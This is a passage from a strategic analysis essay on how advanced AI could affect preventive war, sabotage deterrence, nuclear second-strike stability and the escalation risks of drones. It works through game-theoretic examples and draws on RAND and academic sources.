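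Suppose that 15 of the 25 comes from the risk of uncontrolled AGI, and that alignment removes that risk. The countries move from the second column to the third. Alignment leaves each of them 10 worse off if they would otherwise have kept to a steady pace, and 15 better off if they would have raced anyway. So whether alignment helps depends on whether fear of losing control would have held the two countries back. Alignment may also raise A, since an AGI is worth more to an owner who can direct it, and this makes racing more tempting still. A leader who could be relied on to share the benefits would raise B and make racing less tempting.

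Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to appear with probability p, and the countries meanwhile profit from ordinary AI. Let C be what each earns in a round if both stay steady, and F what a country earns by accelerating alone. Neither will break away if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With a shared cost of 10, the bracketed term is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, staying steady has to yield only 0.67 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, staying steady has to yield 6 more, so cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer. Countries can do better if each threatens to race permanently once the other races, but they have to be able to detect a breach.

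Neither country in this model can attack the other. War appears only as part of the shared cost, and the two countries are identical and have the same information. The model explains why a leader might keep racing, and Powell's explains why the other side might then strike. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), treats the race between the United States and China as a series of such interactions and suggests that shared risks can create the conditions for cooperation. Loss of control is one of the risks the two countries most clearly share.

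### Would a state actually attack?

Powell's model shows that a preventive war over AI would make sense under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Burdette and Demelash (2025) tried to find out in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assumed that progress towards AGI would continue and asked what the political consequences would be. Their framework has four variables, which *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter on AI research, quotes from the revised study. The second column below relates them to the province.

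| Variable | In the example | What would make an attack less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | From 0.5 to 0.9 in one year, for good | AI spreads slowly, and laggards can catch up |
| How well force would work | A war settles who owns the province | The rival can rebuild, or has scattered its data centres |
| What force would cost | 0.5 for each side | The attack could escalate to nuclear war |
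| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | The stronger side will take all it can | The rival seems likely to leave weaker states alone |

The last of these covers fear of extortion as well as fear of invasion. A state may strike because it expects a stronger rival to make intolerable demands later, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack.

Burdette and Demelash then worked through three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war. They concluded that the absolute probability of war was low, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, retains both findings. According to the passages that Clark quotes, an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially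 if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for developing it first.

The stronger state may be the more likely attacker. A monopolist whose rival is about to catch up is also a declining side. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 0.9 this year and will be 0.5 from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5. Waiting is worth at most 5, which is 1 for this year plus 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 = 4 for the rest. The monopolist's incentive to fight is about as strong as that of a state that fears a rival's monopoly. It is probably also better able to attack, since it can use its AGI to plan the strike and limit retaliation. And it has seen what AGI can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast.

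Intent alignment matters more to the monopolist's decision to strike than to its rival's. A state that knows its AGI doesn't obey it has no real monopoly to defend, but a state that fears a rival's monopoly might strike whether or not it expects the rival's AGI to be obedient. So a strike by the monopolist, which Burdette and Demelash thought more likely, is also the scenario that depends more on alignment.

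The low overall estimate seems reasonable, mainly because attacking a great power is so dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a state might be unable to eliminate its rival's AI programme, and that it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. But it also compares the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States did risk nuclear war. A government might do so again if it saw that its rival's best AIs had begun to improve themselves at an accelerating rate. The risk could also increase greatly and still be low in absolute terms. Even a 2% chance of war between nuclear powers would be alarming.

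Whether the weaker state strikes first depends a good deal on what it expects to happen to it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines whether China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless. China has strong reasons to follow American projects closely, and American labs probably can't keep its spies out, so its beliefs about them should be fairly accurate. But more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might see the danger too late to do much about it. IAPS also argues that the size of the gap between the two countries matters, rather than whether either has crossed a particular threshold.

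### Threatening sabotage

A state that expects a bid for AI dominance to provoke an attack might not make the bid. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states rely on this deterrent, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises MAIM as an arrangement in which any state that made an aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks on the training of a model and bomb data centres if the cyberattacks failed.

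The proposal is meant to work whether or not the AI is aligned, because rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in both cases. A state that loses control of a superintelligence endangers everyone, and one that keeps control has its rivals at its mercy. But the state building the AI has less reason to hold back if it is certain the AI will obey, because it no longer fears losing control. Only the threat of sabotage would then restrain it, and that threat would have to outweigh the prospect of permanent supremacy.

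Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, all at RAND, doubted that it would be. Mazarr repeated their main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be good enough to justify starting a war. And since AI improves gradually, there is no obvious moment to attack. A state might also expect to reach superintelligence before its rival decided to attack. Mazarr preferred a mixture of restraint, mutual assurance and resilience.

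The objection about thresholds may be the most serious, because it affects both sides. If nobody knows what would trigger sabotage, a state may trigger it by accident, or may discover that it can go a little further each month without any response. Nuclear deterrence has a similar problem in borderline cases, but a nuclear explosion is at least easy to recognise. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that sabotage doesn't have to destroy a whole industry, since one well-placed cyberattack might ruin a training run worth billions. That would make the threat easier to carry out, but it would delay the project only until the damage was repaired.

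Small acts of sabotage are also hard to deter. In his chapter for the collection, Mueller pointed out that the victim may not be able to tell who did it, and that a threat to answer a corrupted data set with nuclear weapons is not believable. Retaliating against the attacker's AI sector might not help either, because a state that was losing the race could be quite willing to accept damage to its own AI sector in exchange for greater damage to its opponent's. If attacks of this kind became routine, one of them could escalate into the war that MAIM was supposed to prevent.

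### What leaders believe, and how fast they learn

Mueller thinks that stability would depend less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. If they wrongly believe that a rival is about to become invincible, they have the same motive to strike as if they were right. In the same collection, Fearon argues that AGI won't overturn nuclear deterrence, but even if he is right, leaders who believe otherwise would still have a motive to strike. Leaders would also act on their beliefs about whether a rival's AI is obedient, which a government has no easy way to check.

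Chinese leaders might doubt, for instance, whether Washington could control an AGI that a private American lab had built, since an AGI that faithfully served the lab might not serve the government. Mueller thought such doubts could make China less interested in a preventive attack. China might also be happy to let the Americans develop AGI first, then steal what it could and put the technology to better use, in which case sabotage would work against its own plans.

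But Mueller thought that a war would require deterrence to fail, as well as a motive to attack. States and leaders have always had plenty of reasons to hate each other, yet wars between states are rare. He gave Japan in 1941 as an example of desperation leading a state to attack, and thought Chinese leaders who faced a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly desperate.

Careless claims about AGI can therefore be dangerous. Mueller advised the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, but admitted that the American government has little control over this, because AI companies attract investors by making such claims. Clark thought that government advisers may make preventive attacks more likely if they persuade leaders that AI will transform the world, but leave those leaders unprepared if they keep quiet. Saying less than one believes also seems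 a poor basis for peace when the other side has its own experts and can see the same progress.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, in their chapters of the collection, disagreed about whether faster progress would help. Kreps argued that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far the others have got or what they intend. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly unsure about each other from 1945 to 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI came sooner, and in the open, this period would be shorter. AGI might then help governments foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Kreps assumed that rivals could at least follow one another's test results and use of computing power, but conceded that a state might gain by hiding its work while others were open about theirs.

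Brundage thought speed itself was the danger. Companies already cut corners on safety when competition is fierce, and states would too. The Cold War rivals took decades to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, set up hotlines and get used to talking. AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with poor information.

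Powell's result supports Brundage's position, at least on preventive war. In the province example, both sides know everything, and they fight because the shift comes too fast for any payment to offset. Complete openness would only let the declining side see more clearly what was coming. Openness helps when leaders overestimate a rival. If they put its chance of success at 30% and the true figure is 5%, learning the truth would bring their estimate back below the 14% at which the declining side attacks. So Kreps has a good case for transparency but a weaker one for acceleration.

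Their forecasts also affected their conclusions. Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long period of uncertainty that could be shortened. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since they wrote has been much closer to what Brundage expected, so there may be little of that uncertain period left to shorten.

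### Making a strike less worthwhile

A government that fears a preventive attack can spread out its data centres, harden them and keep spare capacity, so that no single strike would stop its work. Clark quotes Burdette and Demelash recommending this if AGI turns out to depend on enormous data centres. Mueller grouped such defences under "protect and preempt", one of three approaches. The other two are threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival or rewarding it for restraint. The three can conflict. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also strengthens it, and the forces needed for retaliation can look like preparations for an attack.

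RAND's work in 2026 has leaned towards resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. It would do so by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and by preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson makes the related economic argument that countries compete over the long run for the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that copes well with failures has an advantage over one that merely builds the best models.

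In Powell's terms, preparing to counter a rival's new weapons makes the shift in power smaller. One year's yield might then be enough to keep the peace, as it was when the odds moved by only 0.05 a year. Another advantage of Frelinger and Mueller's approach is that neither government has to trust the other or know whether the other's AI is obedient.

Protecting data centres does less to prevent attacks that involve only small losses for the attacker. As Mueller noted, a defender who can't impose large losses has to make an attack nearly certain to fail. In the original example, suppose the declining side could try to sabotage the AI project and lose only 0.05 by trying, with no risk of retaliation. If the sabotage succeeded, the odds would stay even and that side could expect 5, compared with 1.4 from waiting. The attempt would be worth making with a chance of success as low as 1.4%.

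Resilience also undermines MAIM, which works only if each side can wreck the other's project. Mueller mentioned the possibility of leaving American data centres open to attack to reassure China, but thought this would be difficult because the industry is large, has a lot of spare capacity, and belongs to several private companies that would have to agree. A country that hardens its data centres makes it harder for rivals to stop its AI project with a small strike later. If those rivals already fear its AI, they may strike before the hardening is finished.

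## Whether a lead in AI can defeat nuclear deterrence

The case for a preventive attack rested on an AI that would raise one side's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.9. Between nuclear powers, winning on the battlefield matters less, because a loser with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, can still destroy the winner's cities. This deterrent was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. An AI that removed a rival's second-strike capability would leave that rival at the mercy of the AI's owner, a much larger shift in power than an AI that only won battles would bring.

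Suppose governments A and B dispute a province worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. Raising A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the bargaining range for A's share from 40–60 to 80–100. If both governments also have secure nuclear forces, and war would carry a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear exchange that each counts as a loss of 1,000, each government's expected cost of war rises by 100. Both then prefer any division of the province to fighting, whether A's chance of winning is 0.5 or 0.9, so A's stronger army no longer forces B to give way. But if A's AI could disarm B first, A would almost certainly win at little cost, and would refuse any share below about 90.

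### How a lead might disarm a rival

Policy papers routinely suggest that AGI could change war as much as nuclear weapons did. Fearon cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) as one of many examples. The fear is that the first state to get AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about the problem for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, described three ways a lead in AI might defeat nuclear deterrence in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The leading state could find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry orders to retaliate, or build defences that stop any surviving missiles. AI might help with each. It could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar to find submarines, and it could search far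 more satellite images for mobile launchers than human analysts can. It could also look for ways into a rival's command network, which Winter-Levy considers the most plausible threat to command systems and the hardest to assess.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading state could then deploy large numbers of radar satellites to detect the wakes of submarines, and laser satellites to detect submarines up to 200 metres below the surface. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. The same radar would locate mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that escaped the strike.

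New weapons could also make leaders more willing to attack. Pimpale expects missiles to become so accurate that very small warheads could destroy hardened silos. A first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, and governments have started wars that killed tens of thousands.

Pimpale's argument depends heavily on relative costs. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country can't afford to defend itself against a large arsenal. He imagines AI reducing the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the two prices equal.

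Even a tenfold reduction in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. At two space-launch companies, research and development took 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of production, which includes some office work but also materials, welding and assembly. Pimpale is right that a large lead would change what each side can afford, but his figures do not show that the change would favor attackers.

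### A strike that nobody can rehearse

In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon begins his reply by asking what even a superintelligent AI could not do. If we assume it could do anything that physics allows, the only policy that makes sense is to destroy all AI research everywhere, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. But some limits seem firm. An AI can't predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It also can't predict whether a war will break out in a given year, since that depends on too many events that nobody can observe.

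Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons made it possible to hurt an enemy's population without first beating its army. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its forces and economy, or on its allies. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny compared with either. Yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up. If an enormous economic lead achieves so little against North Korea, AI-driven growth should not give a state much power to conquer a nuclear rival either.

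North Korea is an imperfect example of nuclear deterrence. As Fearon acknowledges, it can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles, and nobody invaded it in the decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. Still, it is hard to think of a nuclear-armed state that a stronger enemy has overrun.

AGI could undo this protection only by making possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work, and no one could test them together beforehand. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also would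 not know the 95% figure was right, because it would come from a simulation.

Lalwani imagines telling the American president that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are. If the AI is intent-aligned, the president has one less reason to doubt it, because it isn't lying to start a war. A government that distrusted its AI would be unlikely to risk its cities on the AI's advice. But an aligned AI would also try to tell the president how much it didn't know, and even an honest claim would still need testing.

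Defenders would not stand still in the meantime. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest many countermeasures, several of which need no advanced AI:

| What the attacker tries to do | What the defender can do |
|---|---|
| Track submarines | Play recordings of submarines underwater, jam sensors, or patrol in protected waters close to home |
| Find mobile launchers | Hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or move the real ones faster and at unpredictable times |
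| Disable the command system | Keep it physically separate from outside networks (an "air gap"), use several independent systems, or give submarine captains sealed orders |
| Shoot down missiles | Add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver the bomb by underwater drone or smuggling |

Decoys can be effective. Suppose a state mixes 20 real launchers with 180 dummies, and an attacker who can't tell them apart has enough warheads for 100 targets. On average ten launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is less than one in a million. This is a problem for Pimpale's argument that the leading state could outspend its rival, because a dummy costs much less than a launcher and may use up as many of the attacker's warheads. AI changes the result only if it can reliably distinguish launchers from dummies.

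Perfect missile defence looks harder still. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A state facing such a defence could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

### Can better computers solve it?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist argues that combining data from all the sensors such a strike needs may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work would grow so quickly with the size of the problem that no ordinary computer, and perhaps no quantum computer, could finish it. The defender could make the problem harder at will by adding decoys, and could use AI to design better deceptions.

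Winter-Levy does not go quite that far, and arguments of this type generally call for caution. The writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that they leave out extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Proofs of intractability also usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, while a military planner might manage with a good approximate solution to an ordinary case.

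That objection is weaker here than it would be against a claim about planning delivery routes, because the attacker needs near certainty about every weapon and the defender can deliberately create hard cases. Missing information probably protects the defender more reliably than limits on computing power do. If a real launcher and a dummy look identical to every available sensor, a faster computer won't tell them apart. Better sensors might, but a state has to build and deploy them, and its rival may notice.

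### An auction in risk

Fearon argues that if both sides keep some ability to retaliate, a serious dispute between them resembles an auction more than a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few weapons, and the side that cares more may outbid a stronger opponent.

Suppose a province is worth 100 to A and 300 to B, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A should be willing to accept up to about a 9% risk of nuclear war to get the province, and B up to about 23%. B can therefore accept more risk than A even if A's army is ten times as strong. This limits what a state with a lead in AI can extract from a nuclear power, but nuclear war remains possible, because both sides may accept more risk the more they care about what is in dispute, such as Taiwan or Kashmir.

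In the same example, A might gain from an AI that falls far short of disarming B. If better targeting and missile defence cut A's loss in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 200, A should be willing to run a risk of up to 33%, which is more than B should be willing to run. Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about whether an attacker's losses can fall that far. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that using AI to destroy 90% of an arsenal would make little difference, since the remaining 10% would still be devastating. American policy has long been based on the view that it does matter, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

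Fearon thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely even if AI improved its prospects, but he takes marginal improvements seriously because a state that felt its deterrent weakening would build more weapons and change how it deployed them. In an intense crisis, each side might also fear that the other was about to strike first. Winter-Levy adds that several ways of protecting a deterrent, such as driving launchers faster or letting junior commanders order a launch, make accidents more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects states confident in their second-strike forces to be less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. An AI lead could therefore make war more likely by weakening that confidence, even if it never made a disarming strike possible.

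### Where the reply is weaker

Fearon's argument applies only to the nine states that have nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI could help a state conquer a country without them, or take territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. Drones have already helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. In an attack on Taiwan, better targeting could help China disable American forces early. For two governments without nuclear weapons, a jump in one side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 is as dangerous as in the original example, unless a nuclear ally would risk its own cities for one of them.

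Countermeasures also take time. Winter-Levy points out that the United States was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter and they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. That advantage never gave the United States the ability to disarm the Soviet Union. But if AI improved within weeks or months, one side could gain a similar temporary advantage before the other knew about it. Rivals can see a state building interceptors and ocean sensors, but they can't see it improving the software that analyses its existing satellite images.

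Even after a rapid breakthrough, a military would need time to test the system, rewrite its plans and persuade a leader to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union while they had a nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, partly because they doubted that the public would tolerate it. Fast progress makes Fearon's conclusion less certain, but a leader with a temporary advantage might still not attack.

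Leaders may also act on a mistaken belief that their deterrent is vulnerable. Lieutenant General Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Reassurance is difficult because a strike on the deterrent can't be tested, so neither side can prove whether it would work.

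### What the December 2026 cryptography findings change

Part of Fearon's reply relies on encryption. Some orders to nuclear forces have to travel by radio, especially those to submarines and mobile launchers. Fearon expected that states could protect these links by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes, held by both sender and receiver.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*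 (2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency had already confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. But according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026), nobody has disclosed whether the flaws break those algorithms or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

The announcement shows that AI can find flaws in mathematics that the internet depends on, so a state can't assume an encryption method will remain secure just because people have failed for years to break it. The leading state may also learn of a flaw first. Both companies told the American government and kept the details from everyone else, so it may now know of flaws in other countries' encryption that those countries don't know about. That advantage may not last, since two companies found weaknesses independently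 and others could too.

It does not show that anyone can read or forge nuclear orders, and the companies' statement does not mention military systems. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to list their public-key algorithms and deal with equipment they cannot update. Public-key methods let two parties agree on a secret over an open line. A navy can avoid relying on them for launch orders by giving a submarine its secret keys before it sails.

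Those keys would normally work with a symmetric cipher, in which both sides use the same secret. In the nearest published result, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The attack did not affect any system in use.

Fearon's printed codes would still work even if an AI completely broke the encryption. An AI can find no mathematical pattern in a message encoded with a table of random digits if the table is as long as the message and both sides use it only once and keep it secret. The method is too cumbersome for most communications but practical for a short launch order. Cutting the radio link would not necessarily prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain what to do if a nuclear attack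 has destroyed the country.

The danger is greater for older equipment and for the ordinary messages around a nuclear force, such as maintenance schedules or travel plans, which could help an attacker locate weapons. States can switch to the newer standards, which appear unaffected, but switching won't protect messages that a rival has already recorded. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment on sale now may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

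## Cheaper wars and fewer people able to refuse

Nuclear weapons discourage war by making it ruinous for both sides. In conflicts where they aren't used, AI could let the side with the better machines fight with fewer losses. The usual worry is that leaders will go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers, because they won't have to expect deaths among their own troops. *Armed UAV in conflict escalation and inter-state crisis* (2023), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues more cautiously that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they give the states that own them the impression that force carries little risk.

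In Fearon's model, lower costs of war do not produce a war on their own. They matter more when one side has to guess how much the other would suffer from fighting.

### How costs change the demand

In the earlier example, governments A and B each have an even chance of winning a province worth 100 in a war. War would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. A does not know b, but considers it equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to C.

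A makes one final demand for 50 + d, which would leave B with 50 − d. War is worth 50 − b to B, so B accepts if b is at least d and fights if b is smaller. The chance of war is therefore d/C. A gets 50 + d if B accepts and 50 − a if B fights, so on average A gets

(1 − d/C)(50 + d) + (d/C)(50 − a) = 50 + d − d(d + a)/C.

For each small increase in d, A gains 1 and loses (2d + a)/C. A does best where the two are equal, at d = (C − a)/2. Dividing by C gives the chance of war:

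(1 − a/C)/2.

If A's cost is at least C, A demands no more than 50 and there is no war. The table shows what happens when machines cut the costs of one side or both.

| Who gets cheaper machines | A's cost | B's cost, as A sees it | What A demands | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 to 20 | 55 | 25% |
| Only A | 2 | 0 to 20 | 59 | 45% |
| Only B | 10 | 0 to 12 | 51 | 8% |
| Both, in the same proportion | 2 | 0 to 4 | 51 | 25% |

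When only A's costs fall, A asks for more, because a refusal would hurt it less. When only B's costs fall, A becomes more careful and war becomes less likely. So in this model the danger comes from a fall in A's costs alone, and it is greatest in the years when A has the machines and B does not. A still has good reason to buy them, because its average result rises from 51.25 to 54.05 even though it fights much more often.

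The last row assumes that A's uncertainty about B's cost shrinks along with the costs, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose instead that A's cost starts at 10 and B's lies between 8 and 28, and that machines then cut each side's cost by 8. A demands 59 both before and after the cut, and B refuses only if its cost is below 9. The chance of war is 5% before the cut, but 45% afterwards, when B's cost lies between 0 and 20. Equal savings can therefore raise the risk of war too, if A remains just as uncertain about B's cost.

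RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances, lowering the economic costs of war and raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. The dissertation recommends that the United States improve its prospects of success and make mobilisation cheaper, since an attacker is more likely to believe a promise of help that costs little to keep. This fits the table, where cheaper war for the side facing the demand makes peace more likely.

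Other researchers at RAND are more optimistic. The overview *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes their July 2025 study, which concluded that AI might, on balance, strengthen international stability.

### Whether people approve more readily of sending machines

Researchers have tested the claim about soldiers' lives mostly with surveys on drones. In *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported its 2016 survey of 259 Americans. The survey asked about a territorial dispute involving the respondents' own country or a close ally. Half read about drones and half about aircraft with crews, and in both cases the aircraft had a 50% chance of being lost if sent.

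| Americans who approved of | With drones | With crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the aircraft into the disputed area | 52% | about 42% |
| Shooting down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shooting down the next one the other side sends | 23% | 64% |

The first row supports the worry that people are more willing to go to war when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk, though the gap is only about ten points. The survey also covered 656 people recruited as experts, nearly half of whom had served in the military, and 263 people in India. Both groups were more willing to send drones than crews, but the difference was smaller than among the American public.

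Part of that gap may come from what people infer from the choice of weapon. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, pointed out that leaders may choose drones for conflicts that are especially dangerous for ground troops, so someone who reads about a drone strike may imagine a different war from someone who reads about soldiers. Walsh and Schulzke's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* had asked whether reducing the cost of conflict encourages war. McDonald and Walsh repeated and extended its design in three experiments, but led people to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack used drones or troops. Support for the attack was then the same for both.

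The RAND dissertation also found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for intervening in a hypothetical conflict. Moral arguments had the largest influence. So it is far from clear that voters support a war much more because machines will fight it.

Leaders may still see an advantage that voters do not, because leaders have to answer for casualties. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which American presidents and national security officials were more willing to use drones than crewed aircraft. Once a small clash has begun, however, the same weapons could make it less likely to grow if losing a machine provokes less anger than losing a crew.

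### After a drone goes down

Lin-Greenberg tested this with 28 people with military experience, in seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to advise a commander on a crisis between two invented countries, Dakastan and Katunia. Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died.

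All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. The teams that lost a drone preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one army officer said. Players on these teams joked about sending Katunia a bill. Among the teams that lost a crew, one officer said the gloves were off, and two of the three teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

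Only seven games were played, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the teams would have chosen strikes regardless of what they lost, the chance of random assignment giving exactly those three the scenario in which the crew died would be 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

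Real crises have followed the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

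These findings have limits. All the players were American, none was an elected politician, and each team responded to a script instead of a live opponent. Lin-Greenberg thinks a state that kept losing drones might eventually retaliate hard, especially if it had few to spare. In the CNAS survey, people in India were much more willing than Americans to escalate over a drone, and the difference between their responses to drones and crews was not statistically significant. India's long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir may have made such clashes seem more normal.

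People are also more willing both to send drones and to fire at them, so there is more shooting to begin with. For a rough estimate, we can treat each percentage in the American answers as the chance that a government would act. The chance that one side sends an aircraft, the other shoots it down and the first then retaliates is about 9% with drones (0.52 × 0.72 × 0.23) and 12% with crews. But a government that flew drones on one and a half times as many occasions would lose that advantage.

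More importantly, the restraint depends on nobody dying, and the drone in the wargame was unarmed. When an armed machine kills people, the other side has a reason to retaliate, even though the machine's owner has lost no one.

### Machines in the wars of 2025 and 2026

The American and Israeli attack on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how lopsided this can be. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and 13,000 within a month. They used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites *The Washington Post* for the same first-day figure and attributes part of the speed to AI. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun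 İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that, according to a senior Pentagon official, xAI's AI model Grok was also used in the strikes.

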